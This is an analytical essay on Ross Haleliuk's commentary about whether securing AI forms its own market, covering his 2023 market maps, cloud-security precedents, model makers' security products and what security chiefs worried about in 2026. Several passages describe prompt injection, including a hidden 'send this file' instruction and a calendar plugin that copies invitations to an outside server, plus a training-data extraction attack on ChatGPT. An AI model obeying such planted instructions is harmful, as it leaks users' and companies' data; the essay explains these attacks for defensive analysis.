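# Ross Haleliuk on the market for securing AI

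## Haleliuk and his 2023 map of the AI security market

Ross Haleliuk writes *Venture in Security*, a newsletter about how companies choose cybersecurity products, how startups sell them, and where investors put their money. Since 2023 he has asked whether security for AI is a market of its own. Security for AI means products that protect AI models, the applications that run on them, and the data they handle. To count as a market here, it has to be a category, a kind of product that buyers budget for separately and that can support independent companies. Haleliuk first addressed the subject in two market maps, published in April and July 2023.

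In Cyber Thoughts' *EP 13*, a 2025 podcast interview, Haleliuk recalled that he grew up in Ukraine, studied history and political science, moved to Canada, and worked in retail, e-commerce and financial technology before he switched to security. He became head of product at LimaCharlie, a California company whose tools help organisations detect and respond to threats. He found plenty of good technical blogs on security, but almost nobody explained how companies buy or how vendors go to market. He had spent many months working that out for his own job, so he began writing it down. His book, *Cyber for Builders*, a guide to founding a security startup, grew out of the posts, which already amounted to about a third of it. According to *Ross Haleliuk*, a profile on the website of the security training organisation SANS, his newsletter has over 500,000 readers a year and the book won the SANS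 Book of the Year award.

### His commercial interests

Haleliuk makes his living in the industry he analyses. Vendors pay to place messages in his newsletter, *Venture in Security*, and he labels them as sponsorship. In May 2026, the newsletter ran messages from two companies that sell AI security (Haleliuk, 2026). Varonis advertised a product that finds the AI systems inside a company, including shadow AI, the tools employees use without the company's knowledge or approval. Island advertised control over AI sessions from the browser.

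Varonis also used its advertisement to criticize "point solutions that monitor prompts", meaning products that each handle one narrow security problem. Much of Haleliuk's writing is about whether such products can survive on their own, and the advertisement appeared near the top of a post in which he argued that companies do not need 200 disconnected tools. His argument matched the sponsor's pitch, but the sponsorship probably didn't influence it, because he has been advocating security fundamentals for so long.

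He also invests. Dark Reading's *Ross Haleliuk*, a contributor profile from his years at LimaCharlie, lists him as a startup advisor, an angel investor (who puts personal money into young companies) and a venture scout (who finds deals for a fund). He does not say in the text of either 2023 map whether he held shares in any company on it. When he announced his employer's funding in Venture in Security's *LimaCharlie Secures 5.45 Million in Seed Funding*, however, he told readers that he was part of the startup.

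Haleliuk later founded his own company. SC Media's *Ross Haleliuk* describes him as co-founder and chief executive of a cybersecurity startup in stealth mode, meaning its product was not yet public. In March 2026 he attended RSAC, a major annual security conference, as the founder of what he called a venture-backed startup. In Venture in Security's *5 unexpected takeaways and one big prediction from RSAC*, he wrote that his company was one of six finalists in a startup accelerator run by CrowdStrike, AWS and NVIDIA, but he did not name it. CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, lists the six as Above Security, Capsule Security, Evoke Security, Jazz, Nimble Security and Vivid Security. Haleliuk writes about Jazz, the winner, as somebody else's company. It is unclear from his post and CrowdStrike's list which of the other five is his, and therefore what he sells.

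Capsule sells protection for AI agents, and a founder in that business would have an obvious stake in whether security for AI counts as a category. That stake doesn't apply to 2023, when Haleliuk's day job was at a company that sold general tools for security teams. The interest most relevant to the maps is his undisclosed angel investments.

### Security for AI and AI for security

The April map appeared in *AI for security is here now we need security for AI*, a VentureBeat guest article built on the distinction in its title. AI for security is the use of AI to do security work, such as sorting alerts or finding software flaws. Haleliuk's examples were Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams, and ShiftLeft, a vendor that had renamed itself Qwiet AI. He expected tens or even hundreds of vendors to launch similar products. He complained that hardly anyone was discussing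 security for AI, which means securing the AI systems themselves.

Security products that use AI are easy to confuse with products that secure AI, because vendors label both "AI". A company that buys an AI assistant to sort its security alerts has not protected its AI models, and it has added another AI system that someone must secure.

Haleliuk argued for treating security for AI as a specialism. AI systems have the same coding flaws as other software, and existing code security covers those. But they also learn from large amounts of data, which exposes them to other attacks. An attacker can corrupt the training data, tamper with the algorithm, steal the finished model, or feed it crafted inputs and study the outputs to extract information. Haleliuk granted that people and tools from data, software and cloud security might cover all this by working together, but he still thought the case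 for a distinct specialism was strong.

Haleliuk acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He found no news of any AI system being hacked, and thought this was because nobody had detected a hack yet. To show how much damage a faulty algorithm can do, he cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes, but noted that the cause was a software bug, not an attack. His argument in April 2023 therefore rested on how AI systems could fail rather than on losses that a buyer could cite.

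Haleliuk's list of attacks is also dated. He did not mention prompt injection or discuss employees who give company data to a chatbot. Those two threats, together with attacks on the model supply chain, now make up much of what AI security vendors offer to stop.

### Three threats and the products against them

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker gets a model to follow their instructions by planting text in its input. This works because a language model receives instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. For example, if a document contains the hidden words "send this file to the following address", an AI agent asked to summarise it may send the file.

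FinTech Global's *Capsule Security exits stealth with $7m seed round* (2026) reports that Capsule found a critical flaw of this type in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, and another in Salesforce's Agentforce. Capsule published the research alongside its own launch, so it also served as advertising. But the Copilot flaw was real, since it has been patched and added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

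The products against prompt injection are mostly filters and guards. When Axios published *Inside the startup market trying to capitalize on AI security* (2023), the Swiss startup Lakera was already offering a firewall-like tool that screened a model's inputs and outputs. Capsule's product works later, after an agent receives a prompt but before it acts. This difference matters more as agents gain the power to do things, because an injected agent with access to email can send the customer list to a stranger instead of just producing a bad answer, as an injected chatbot would.

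Data leakage is confidential information leaving a company, here through the AI tools that its staff or software use. It doesn't require an attacker. An employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot to get a summary has put that contract on another company's servers. A company can forbid the tools. Alumni Ventures' *AI Is Coming*, a venture investor's blog post, recalls that Apple, Samsung and JPMorgan first responded to the risks of AI by banning AI tools altogether, and argues that blanket bans stifle innovation. The point seems fair, though the post praises startups that sell the alternative, a product that discovers which AI tools people use and then checks or blocks what they send. Varonis and Island advertise roughly this kind of product.

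The model supply chain consists of the models, datasets and code libraries that a company takes from outside to build its AI systems. An attacker may have tampered with any of them. For example, the author of a plugin that lets an AI agent read a calendar might hide an instruction in it to copy every meeting invitation to an outside server. A company whose developer installs the plugin is compromised even if its own code is clean. The investor Salesforce Ventures argued in its announcement *Welcome, Protect AI!* (2023) that new tools were needed because machine learning relies on data, special files and a vast number of open-source packages as well as code.

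Products that address this threat inventory and inspect the outside components. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes a recent one that checks plugins, skills (packaged instructions for an agent) and MCP servers (connectors that give a model access to outside tools) for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and supply chain risks.

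The calendar plugin is a supply chain attack that delivers a prompt injection, which then causes a data leak. A filter on the model's inputs, a plugin scanner, or a tool that watches outgoing data might each stop it. Vendors who started from different threats can therefore compete for the same budget, and a buyer may reasonably ask why they need more than one product.

### The July 2023 map

Haleliuk redrew the map after three months because so much had changed. Everyone seemed to him to be trying to build a company on large language models, and most of the risks were not yet understood. Venture in Security's *Securing AI* (2023) covers what he calls AI/ML (machine learning) security solutions. He left out compliance and governance products for AI, tools that solve privacy problems, and security products that merely use language models.

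Excluding products that merely use language models follows from Haleliuk's own distinction. His other exclusions are more of a problem. A tool that lists which AI services the staff use looks a lot like governance, and a tool that keeps client records out of a chatbot looks a lot like privacy, so a strict reading of his rules could remove a good part of the market for stopping data leakage. Security chiefs were still telling him in 2026 that they worried about such leaks. The April version was also narrow, covering only vendors that secure models. Haleliuk left out encryption, data security and cloud security, although he called those fields critical to the security of AI.

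As in April, the chart plots money raised on the horizontal axis and the number of LinkedIn followers on the vertical. Haleliuk describes the method as simple and "meant to exclude bias". He concedes that neither number is a true sign of business success, but argues that both correlate with traction in the market and that startups routinely pay attention to them. In April he had been blunter about follower counts, saying that they were not the best metric but that no other was ideal either.

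Haleliuk names three companies in his commentary: CalypsoAI, Cranium and Cadea. CalypsoAI had raised $23 million in a Series A, typically a startup's first large funding round, led by Paladin Capital Group with money from Lockheed Martin Ventures, Hakluyt Capital and Expeditions Fund. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, had developed Cranium in its own startup incubator and spun it out. Haleliuk mentions Cadea only as a notable exception, along with Cranium, because most companies on the chart dated from before 2023. He does not mention Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Lakera, Prompt Security or Robust Intelligence in the text, though these startups also worked on AI security. A company's dot on the chart shows its funding and followers, not Haleliuk's opinion of it.

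Haleliuk declined to pick a winner, writing that it was too early and that the field would probably look drastically different in six months. He called the map "most definitely incomplete" because many startups were still working in secret. Until more was known, he advised readers to judge companies by what an outsider can see: capital, headcount, followers, press coverage and the founders' track record.

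### What the axes measure

The chart shows how much capital each company has raised and how many followers it has, but not whether it has customers. Capital raised reflects what investors believed about a company when they invested. A startup can score well on both measures before it has sold anything. Protect AI seems to have been in that position for a while. A launch report reposted by cert.um.ac.ir describes it as "pre-revenue", with 15 employees and new funding to spend in 2023, though its chief executive claimed to have signed up Fortune 500 companies. When Salesforce Ventures announced its investment that July, Protect AI's dot would have moved to the right whether or not the company had any revenue.

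The axes are also not independent. A funding round brings press coverage, which brings followers, and a company with money can hire people to attract more of them. A dot in the top right corner is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Haleliuk claims that these numbers are linked to traction but gives no figures to support this. If anything, startups' efforts to raise the numbers are a reason to trust them less.

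The funding totals are also distorted by age, because they count all the money a company has ever raised and most of these companies predated 2023. Lakera, according to Axios, started in 2021 by securing biometrics, among other things, and only later became known for screening the inputs and outputs of language models. Early investors in a company like that were not investing in the market Haleliuk set out to map.

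Perhaps the worst problem is that the map cannot include incumbents, the established security vendors with existing customers and sales channels. An incumbent does not raise venture money to add an AI product, and its LinkedIn followers belong to the whole company, so there is no sensible place to plot it. Yet if incumbents can add the same protection to products that customers already own, they decide whether the startups have a market. Charting startups by funding makes security for AI look like a separate field partly because it leaves out the companies that might absorb it.

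In Haleliuk's defence, private startups rarely publish their revenue or renewal rates, so he had to plot something else. A count of paying customers, which the map lacks, would have been enough to settle whether security for AI is a category. It would not have shown that the products made anyone safer, for a reason Haleliuk explained well two years later in Cyber Thoughts. There he took up Ian Grigg's idea of a "market for silver bullets", in which neither the buyer nor the seller knows whether the product works. He argued that a trial shows a security team how much trouble a tool will be to run, but reveals little about whether it will stop next year's attack.

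The map supports a claim about supply: investors were funding companies in this field during a downturn, and founders kept starting more of them. Haleliuk claims little more than that. The nearest thing to evidence of demand from those months comes from the sellers. In September 2023, HiddenLayer's chief executive, Chris Sestito, told Axios that potential buyers had become more aware of the risks that AI models pose, which doesn't show that they had budgeted money to address them.

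## Category or feature: the precedents of cloud security and code scanning

Investors were funding AI security startups in 2023, but Haleliuk couldn't tell from this whether customers would keep buying from them. The products might form a category, or each might become a feature, a capability that buyers expect inside a larger product and won't buy alone for long. Haleliuk thinks many supposed categories in security are features. He has looked at two precedents. Cloud security produced large independent companies, but he expects the makers of AI models to absorb code scanning.

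### How cloud security became a market

Haleliuk set out the cloud comparison in Venture in Security's *It's complicated*. He wrote it just over a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so around the turn of 2024. In his account, a security market forms in four steps:

1. A new technology appears, and companies take a few years to feel comfortable experimenting with it.
2. Companies deploy it, optimistic about what it will do for the business. They worry little about security because nobody knows yet what the real risks are.
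3. Attackers find and exploit weaknesses, and vendors start to sell products against them.
4. Buyers get frustrated at needing so many tools for one problem, and a platform emerges, a product that brings under one vendor many functions once sold separately.

Haleliuk says security has usually lagged large companies' adoption of a technology by three to five years. His example is the cloud. Amazon Web Services, now the largest cloud provider, launched its first public service in 2004. The cloud security companies Lacework, Orca and Wiz started in 2015, 2019 and 2020.

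Those dates don't show a lag of three to five years, since Lacework came eleven years after AWS and Wiz sixteen. The figures are consistent only if the lag is counted from when large companies moved to the cloud in earnest, and Haleliuk doesn't say when that was. For AI, three to five years from the release of ChatGPT is late 2025 to late 2027. But if AI takes as long as the cloud did to get from launch to a leading security platform, its equivalent of Wiz will start in about 2038.

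Haleliuk gives two reasons why Wiz and Orca built platforms quickly once they started. First, cloud providers had designed their services around APIs, interfaces through which one program can request data from another. A security vendor could pull a customer's data out of AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, translate it into a common format and run the same checks on all of it. Second, security teams already knew how to keep an inventory of their systems, track vulnerabilities and detect attacks, so founders could rebuild familiar tools for the cloud.

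If AI followed the same path, he reasoned, most businesses would take a few years to adopt it. Many point solutions would appear in the meantime, and a platform would unify them within about five years, around 2029. The first generation of companies, including nearly every startup on his 2023 maps, would not create most of the value.

Some evidence supports the fourth step. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) reproduces Morningstar figures, presumably averages per company, on security tools and vendors. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of tools rose from 60 to 79 while the number of vendors fell from 16 to 12, so buyers went from fewer than four tools per vendor to more than six. Consolidation seems to have reduced the number of suppliers but not the number of functions. A new function such as prompt filtering could therefore spread to every large company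 without supporting any new vendors.

### Why AI might not follow the cloud

Haleliuk then argued that much of the parallel did not hold. Language models, he wrote, had already "shattered everything we know about the adoption of security tools". He said the whole world had become familiar with ChatGPT in a week, whereas the cloud needed years of evangelism. Employees were using it without permission, which created shadow AI, and governments in the US and Europe were already trying to set rules. Although he considered most threats to AI theoretical, prompt injections and leaks of company data had already happened.

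These are all reasons to expect a market sooner, but some are stronger than others. People can know what ChatGPT does without knowing what a prompt injection is. Haleliuk partly concedes this later in the essay, where he calls education about AI the biggest problem because customers who can't tell real risks from theoretical ones can't decide which protections to buy.

Haleliuk's point about employees is stronger, though he overstates the contrast with the cloud. He says a developer couldn't start using AWS without a concerted effort to move the company's infrastructure, but many developers opened AWS accounts on a credit card long before their employers had a cloud strategy. Chatbots differ from the cloud in that they appeal to everyone who writes emails, not just to developers.

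Haleliuk expected government regulation to create demand for compliance first, with companies ticking boxes long before they understood AI well enough to defend it. That spending would go to the compliance products he had left off his July map, and it may do little for a startup that sells a prompt filter.

Adoption has been fast, but security has lagged. Notable Capital, an investor, and Morgan Stanley surveyed the security chiefs of more than 100 large companies for a 2026 report. According to Upstarts Media's *These Startups Can Capitalize On AI Security's Coming Boom (And Doom)*, 71% said they already used AI agents in production, and more than half described their security for such tools as early-stage or immature. Notable Capital has reason to like that result because it invests in security startups. Still, the result is roughly what Haleliuk predicts in his second step, though it has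 happened faster.

Haleliuk's last doubt is a reason to expect the market to develop more slowly, or at least to be riskier. Security companies have usually emerged after the technology they protect has settled. Endpoint security, the protection of laptops and other devices, became a field long after Windows was the standard, and cloud security took off when AWS already led. AI security founders were starting before anyone knew what form the technology would take. Haleliuk could not tell which model maker would win, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection as contenders. Within months, Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff.

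Haleliuk argued that founders could respond in two ways. They could build for one vision of the future, which might bring great gains or ruin the company. He imagined a security founder in 2005 choosing between AWS and SoftLayer, a rival hosting company. Choosing SoftLayer would have looked reasonable, since startups often beat the side projects of large companies, but it would have ruined the founder's company. Alternatively, founders could design something flexible enough to stay valuable whatever happened. Haleliuk thought this sounded great in theory but doubted that anyone could do it.

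He may have been too pessimistic there. Wiz is flexible in this sense because it works across rival clouds, and he himself explains its speed by saying that the clouds' APIs made this possible. Wiz had the advantage of starting after the clouds had settled. But any language model takes in text and puts out text, so a filter that reads prompts can switch fairly easily from one company's model to another's. Products that control agents are harder to adapt, since each agent may connect to different tools in a different way.

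Haleliuk also left open how much security the model makers would build in themselves, which will largely determine how the startups fare. They might copy the cloud providers' "shared responsibility" model, in which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it runs there, leaving room for outside vendors. Or they might include all the required security in their core products, to stand out from competitors and win large customers faster. Haleliuk noted that OpenAI had been quick to learn what enterprises need, but he didn't predict which of the two would happen.

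### The investors' case for a platform

The venture firm Lightspeed was much more confident. Its *Securing AI Is The Next Big Platform Opportunity* (2023), which Haleliuk quotes at length, argues that AI should produce a new category of security platforms because it is as important a building block as internet-delivered software and the public cloud. Internet-delivered software led to Netskope and Zscaler, which control how employees use such services, and the public cloud led to Wiz and other companies that look for dangerous settings in cloud accounts.

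Lightspeed describes AI as a new layer that needs protection in four places: the data that trains and feeds a model, the model itself, the interface people use to query it, and the physical systems it runs on. This list describes the technical work reasonably well, but it is much less convincing as a description of one product. Companies already own the encryption and access controls that protect the data and the firewalls that protect the machines, so only the model and its prompts obviously need something new.

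The evidence of demand is also thin. At a Lightspeed event in New York attended by around 200 IT decision-makers, "a number of hands went up" when the hosts asked who had blocked ChatGPT. Blocking ChatGPT shows concern, but it costs next to nothing, and a company that has done so has less need for a product that makes ChatGPT safe.

Lightspeed itself put the hardest objection to founders. If a company fears that staff will upload data to ChatGPT, why wouldn't its existing firewall or data loss prevention tool (software that stops confidential files from leaving) be enough? Lightspeed also asked who inside a company would buy the product. It didn't answer either question, though AI security needs answers to both to be a category of its own.

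The argument from precedent has stayed popular with investors. Menlo Ventures' *The Next $100B Cybersecurity Opportunity* (2025) repeated it the day after Google announced that it would buy Wiz, citing the internet, mobile and cloud as earlier waves. The argument's weakness is that it considers only successful companies. Every big shift in technology also produced security startups that failed, so a list of Wiz and Zscaler can't show how often a new technology fails to support a new platform. Wiz's sale also complicates the argument, since even the leading example of an independent platform agreed to join a cloud provider whose customers it protects.

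Lightspeed has since invested in both Straiker, a startup that secures AI agents, and Anthropic, a model maker. In Straiker's *Investor Thesis* (2025), a Lightspeed partner praises the startup as part of "the next frontier in Cyber". The same year, Lightspeed led Anthropic's $3.5 billion funding round as its largest investor. It stands to gain whether AI security becomes a category or a model maker absorbs it.

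### Why the first companies rarely win

Haleliuk returned to Wiz in a later Venture in Security essay, *Cyber favors seconds*, to explain why the first company in a security market seldom wins it. Security teams have more problems than time and don't go looking for new risks, so the first vendor has to spend months or years, and its investors' money, persuading buyers that the problem exists. It then sells itself for a few hundred million dollars at best. The next startups meet buyers who already accept the problem, so they only have to offer something clearer, easier or cheaper.

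The early cloud security companies were Evident.io and RedLock, which Palo Alto Networks bought, and Lacework, which Fortinet bought. Wiz and Orca saw a fragmented market without a leading platform and built one. Haleliuk argues that competition even helps startups. Investors and CISOs (the executives who usually decide what security products a company buys) take a second startup as a sign that the problem is real, and analyst firms won't define a category around a single vendor.

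The essay never mentions AI security, but its argument, applied there, suggests that the startups of 2023 paid to educate buyers for the benefit of companies founded later. Haleliuk had earlier written in *It's complicated* that the advantage of being first might for once outweigh the disadvantage, because everyone was talking about AI. The two arguments can't both be fully right. The later one favors me-too startups over pioneers, and it fits his observation that buyers knew about AI but not about its risks.

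The exception is a market that turns out smaller than people hoped. The first companies may still find buyers there, but later ones struggle to grow. Haleliuk thinks this happened in API security, the protection of the interfaces between programs. So the argument supports later AI security startups only if their market is big, which is the point in dispute.

### Claude Code Security

By 2026 Anthropic, a model maker, had announced a security product, Claude Code Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. Shares in security companies fell, some by as much as 20%. On 3 March Haleliuk responded in Venture in Security with *Anthropic won't kill cyber, but it will kill some companies*.

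The companies he had in mind sell static scanners, which search source code for flaws without running it. He reasons that "whoever generates code" can also check and secure it. A separate scanner finds a flaw after the developer has moved on, and the security team then has to chase the developer to fix it. An AI tool that wrote the code, or can at least read all of it, can propose a fix where the developer is working, and the developer can accept it with a click. Once that is normal, a better detection engine or a cleaner report won't justify a separate purchase. In April Haleliuk went further, writing that companies that make developers more productive were already taking over code scanning.

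He didn't extend this to all of application security. He cited startups that review a product's design, and others that monitor software while it runs, as taking off. He also admitted he was no expert in the field.

The share prices are evidence only of what investors feared. Haleliuk does have support from a second model maker making the same move. OpenAI released Codex Security in March, and by April the company said it had helped fix more than 3,000 vulnerabilities, according to Oninvest's *OpenAI, following Anthropic, has released an AI for finding holes in software*. Proving his point would require evidence of customers cancelling scanner contracts, and Haleliuk cites none.

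In Haleliuk's account, most other security work survives because it happens outside the code. Somebody still has to remove old accounts, notice suspicious logins, separate parts of a network, fix cloud settings and restore systems after an attack, and finding flaws in a program does none of this. The investors in Newcomer's *Venture Investors See Big Promise in AI-Native Cybersecurity Startups* took a similar view of the sell-off, and one said that Anthropic isn't targeting Okta, which manages logins, at all.

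Haleliuk expects AI to increase demand for security work. Many weaknesses in companies' systems currently go unexploited because attackers lack the time to find them, and cheap AI removes that limit. AI systems also need protection, since every assistant is a new identity with permissions and every connection to a model is another way for data to leak. In the cloud, faster development created new security problems and several new kinds of product, even though many people had expected the large providers to "solve security". He expects AI to do the same, faster and on a larger scale.

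This doesn't contradict his earlier doubts, which were mainly about timing and which products to build. But a larger security market won't necessarily benefit AI security companies. If an AI assistant is a new identity, a company that manages identities can sell protection for it. Haleliuk predicts that both existing solutions and new vendors will protect AI deployments, and adds that he has no stake in the outcome. That suggests his own startup doesn't sell such protection, though he could still hold angel investments in companies that do.

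OpenAI now also supplies its cybersecurity models to security vendors to build into their products, according to its August announcement, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). It therefore competes with vendors in code security and sells to them elsewhere, much as one would expect from Haleliuk's division between code and the rest of security.

### Do prompt filters and agent monitors go the same way?

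Claude Code Security uses AI to provide security, so it doesn't show how much protection for AI the model makers would build in, which was Haleliuk's older question. But his reasoning might apply there too. If the company that generates code can secure it, perhaps the company that runs a model can also filter its prompts and monitor its agents.

Model makers are well placed to filter prompts. When a customer uses a model over the internet, every prompt already passes through the maker's systems, so the customer has nothing to install. The maker can also train the model to resist injected instructions. A company that used one model for everything would have little reason to pay for a separate filter unless it was much better.

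The code-scanning argument doesn't hold for filtering prompts when a company uses models from several sources. A bank might write software with Claude, answer its customers with an OpenAI model, and run a downloaded model on its own servers for confidential files. Anthropic can scan all of the bank's code, including code Claude didn't write, because any scanner can read the repository, but it can't filter the prompts that the bank sends to OpenAI. To stop account numbers from leaking, the bank would have to set up the same rule in both companies' filters and then find a third filter for its own model. A single filter in front of all three models is much less work, and Wiz offered a similar convenience to companies with several clouds.

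A customer may also want a check that the model maker doesn't control. The maker has an incentive to play down its model's failures, and text that fools a model might fool a filter built on the same model. The same objections apply to an AI that reviews its own code, and Haleliuk evidently expects customers to accept them there. But independence matters more for prompt filters than for code scanners, because a person can read a proposed patch before accepting it, while a filter has to decide immediately. If the filter lets an attack through, the agent may have sent a file before anyone looks.

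The independent vendor could be an established security company rather than a startup. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* reports that eight established vendors bought AI security startups within 18 months. Forrester tells CISOs to expect prompt filtering and agent sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted environment, inside the firewalls and detection products they already use. Prompt filtering can therefore become a feature of existing security products even if model makers don't provide it.

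Agent monitoring has a better claim to be a separate product. A monitor needs data on what an agent did in the company's email, databases and other software, and on whose authority it acted. The model maker sees its own model's requests, but much of the evidence is in systems that belong to other companies. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026) recommends that companies observe agents as they run and tie each one to a clear owner and a strong identity. A company with agents from several makers would want to do this in one place.

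Existing vendors are already well placed for that too. Resilient Cyber's *Frenemies at the Frontier* describes how Datadog, which monitors companies' software, takes in audit logs from Anthropic's Claude Platform, and argues that Anthropic alone can't meet large companies' security needs. However, the logs it describes cover administrators' activity, access keys and logins, not every step an agent takes. Cloud security vendors could build quickly because cloud providers gave them the data they needed. An outside monitor of AI agents depends on the model makers, and on every company whose software the agents use, to do the same.

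## Who buys AI security, and against which threats

AI security needs customers willing to pay for it, whether startups, incumbents or model makers supply it. In 2023, the clearest sign of worry was that companies blocked ChatGPT. Security chiefs feared that employees would paste confidential material into it, OpenAI would train its next model on that material, and an attacker would then get the model to reveal it.

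In Venture in Security's *It's complicated*, Haleliuk quotes Caleb Sima, who chaired the AI Safety Initiative at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Sima thought there was little risk of a language model leaking documents. He said people imagine that the model stores documents and returns them on request, when it actually generates text by predicting the next word.

Sima was probably right about the size of the risk but wrong about the reason, because a model can learn to predict some passages so well that it has in effect memorised them. In November 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on ChatGPT. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began reciting its training data, including people's contact details. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 passages word for word. They couldn't choose which passages came out,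 however, so this would be a poor way to steal one company's contract.

In August 2023 OpenAI began selling a business version of ChatGPT and promised not to train on its customers' data. A company could then deal with the training risk by signing a contract instead of buying a security product. The more ordinary problem of staff who kept using their personal accounts remained.

Haleliuk predicted that companies would tackle compliance before they built real defences. Many security chiefs in the Notable Capital survey admitted that their defences were immature, which suggests he was right that defences would be slow. But immature defences don't show that compliance came first, and Haleliuk doesn't list AI regulation among the worries that security chiefs described to him in 2026.

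### What worried security chiefs in 2026

In his Venture in Security report on the March 2026 RSAC conference, Haleliuk describes practical concerns rather than the AI armageddon he had expected to hear about. Deepfakes hadn't become every CISO's biggest concern, although people had predicted they would by 2025. CISOs told him they didn't fully know where their companies' data was going, because employees were using so many AI tools. They also realised that attackers could now use AI to search for weak logins and unpatched software on a huge scale, and that their teams had never had enough people to fix them all.

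Only the first of these worries, shadow AI, calls for security for AI. A company that fears AI-assisted attackers needs tighter access and faster patching, and would need them even if it used no AI. Most of the excitement Haleliuk found was also about AI for security, such as using AI to test defences or review who has access to what. Jazz, the accelerator winner, applies AI to data loss prevention, a field the industry has struggled with for years. If it works, buyers who worry about leaks to chatbots may buy a better version of a product they already know.

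The concerns Haleliuk reports don't include prompt injection, one of the two threats he had earlier treated as real. This is weak evidence that CISOs don't care about it, because he doesn't say how many CISOs he spoke to. He also writes that the most valuable part of his week was with his startup's customers and prospects, who probably talked about the problems the startup solves.

Haleliuk's more useful observation is that a startup's main rival is the buyer who does nothing. Most of the teams he met were deciding whether to deal with a problem this quarter, this year or ever, rather than comparing ten similar products. He concludes that attention is scarcer than money. In *Cybersecurity is really boring*, Haleliuk (2026) suggests that the attention goes to meetings, persuading other departments to fix dangerous weaknesses, and testing products from vendors who overpromise. He admits that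 this is a guess, not a survey result.

This is a particular problem for a startup that sells protection against prompt injection. A prospective customer that has never noticed such an attack has so far seen no harm from going without protection.

### Why fear and visibility no longer sell

In *AI is one of the two monumental shifts in cyber today*, published in April, Haleliuk argues that the other shift is in how companies buy security. About ten years ago, security teams struggled to see what was wrong in their systems, so vendors sold them scanners that looked for dangerous settings. A scan would quickly turn up something alarming, and the shocked CISO would find the money to buy the scanner.

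But the scanner didn't fix what it found, so the security team had to open tickets and beg other departments to act. If a breach followed, people blamed the team for having known about the gap. Haleliuk says CISOs who hear the same pitch today reply that they already know they have many problems and need a product that will fix them.

He therefore tells founders to start by working out the customer's return on investment, which can come from coverage, efficiency or cost savings. Coverage is how much a product catches. CrowdStrike won customers because it was designed to catch attacks that McAfee, an older antivirus vendor, missed. Haleliuk thinks coverage alone rarely wins customers now, since buyers can't tell which product works better and many already have one that is good enough.

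Efficiency is the work a product saves. Chainguard sells software packages with no known vulnerabilities, so security teams don't have to ask developers to patch them. Cost savings are direct cuts in spending. Cribl grew by helping companies spend less on Splunk, an expensive system for storing and searching logs. A low price can backfire, though, because security buyers tend to take price as a sign of quality. Haleliuk advises offering at least two of the three.

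A tool that only discovers shadow AI fails this test. If it finds 140 AI services in use at a company of 5,000 people, coverage has improved, but the CISO already suspected as much. Somebody must now find out who uses each service and what data went into it, then decide whether to block it. The old scanners became unpopular for the same reason.

The tool is easier to justify if it also acts, for example by removing account numbers from a prompt before it leaves the browser. It might also save money. If 300 employees each expense a $20 monthly chatbot subscription although the company already has licences for them, cancelling the duplicates saves $72,000 a year, a figure the finance department can check. But acting on a prompt requires control of the browser, the network or the employee's device. This is a problem for startups because incumbents often have that control already and can more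 easily add the same functions to their own products.

Vendors still use fear and visibility to sell AI security. In May, Varonis advertised in Haleliuk's newsletter that 83% of organisations use AI but only 13% know what it touches, and that "you can't secure what you can't see". Varonis also promised controls, but it led with a pitch that he had said a month earlier no longer worked. That pitch may still work on some buyers. Island's April advertisement was closer to his advice because it offered to block or redact sensitive data in prompts.

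### Mythos and the case for fundamentals

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which gave buyers a new threat to worry about. According to Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the model could find vulnerabilities in operating systems and internet infrastructure and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Anthropic initially released it to only a limited number of companies.

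Haleliuk replied in a May post that Mythos makes existing weaknesses much easier to exploit but barely changes how a company should defend itself. He says a company should still know what systems it has, patch them, limit who can access each one, and divide its network so that an intruder can't move freely through it. He attributes over 90% of security incidents to a lack of "operational discipline", a term he takes from Yaron Levi, the CISO of Dolby.

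Haleliuk is describing a problem that develops without negligence. Every new employee, contractor and application adds permissions, and after some years nobody is sure which ones they can remove without breaking something. He doesn't think another security product is the main remedy. His best example is a chief technology officer who expected engineers to update their code libraries every week so that vulnerable ones didn't accumulate.

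Haleliuk cites Verizon's annual breach report as evidence that the causes of breaches hardly change. The data fit his claim that attackers mostly use familiar methods, but his figure of "over 90%" is a guess. He doesn't show where it comes from, and a report of that kind couldn't supply it directly. Verizon classifies breaches by such things as how the attacker got in. In its 2025 edition, stolen credentials and exploited vulnerabilities were each the way in for roughly a fifth of breaches. Someone would still have to judge, case by case, whether a more disciplined company would have escaped, and in hindsight almost any breach can count as preventable. Even if the attacker used a flaw that nobody knew about, a critic can blame the victim for not dividing its network.

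Forrester's *Project Glasswing* argues the opposite, that the old methods can't solve the problems Mythos introduces. It argues that 12 companies, many of them competitors, wouldn't have joined forces to limit the damage if those methods were enough. This isn't a strong argument against Haleliuk. Companies that make widely used software do have a new problem, because they must find its flaws before attackers with similar models do, but their customers' job is still to install the fixes.

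The better objection is that patching once a month, which may have counted as doing the basics well five years ago, is too slow if a model can produce a working attack within hours of learning about a flaw. Schneier on Security concludes that systems that can be tested and patched continuously will do best. Haleliuk's story about weekly updates supports that conclusion, so he could accept the objection, but doing the basics at that pace would be a new and expensive project for most companies.

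None of this creates much demand for products that secure AI. Mythos threatens companies whether or not they use AI, and the sensible response is to spend on patching and access controls. These basics even help against prompt injection, since an agent that has no permission to email outsiders can't send them the customer list. But they don't fix the underlying flaw in the model, and no patch reliably does. Prompt injection is therefore the weakest point in Haleliuk's argument and the best reason to buy a specialised product.

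### How many companies run agents?

The size of that budget depends on how widely companies use agents. Haleliuk wrote in Venture in Security on 3 March that most enterprises probably wouldn't deploy AI agents themselves for a while and seemed more likely to buy off-the-shelf tools. But 71% of the organisations in the Notable Capital survey already had agents in production.

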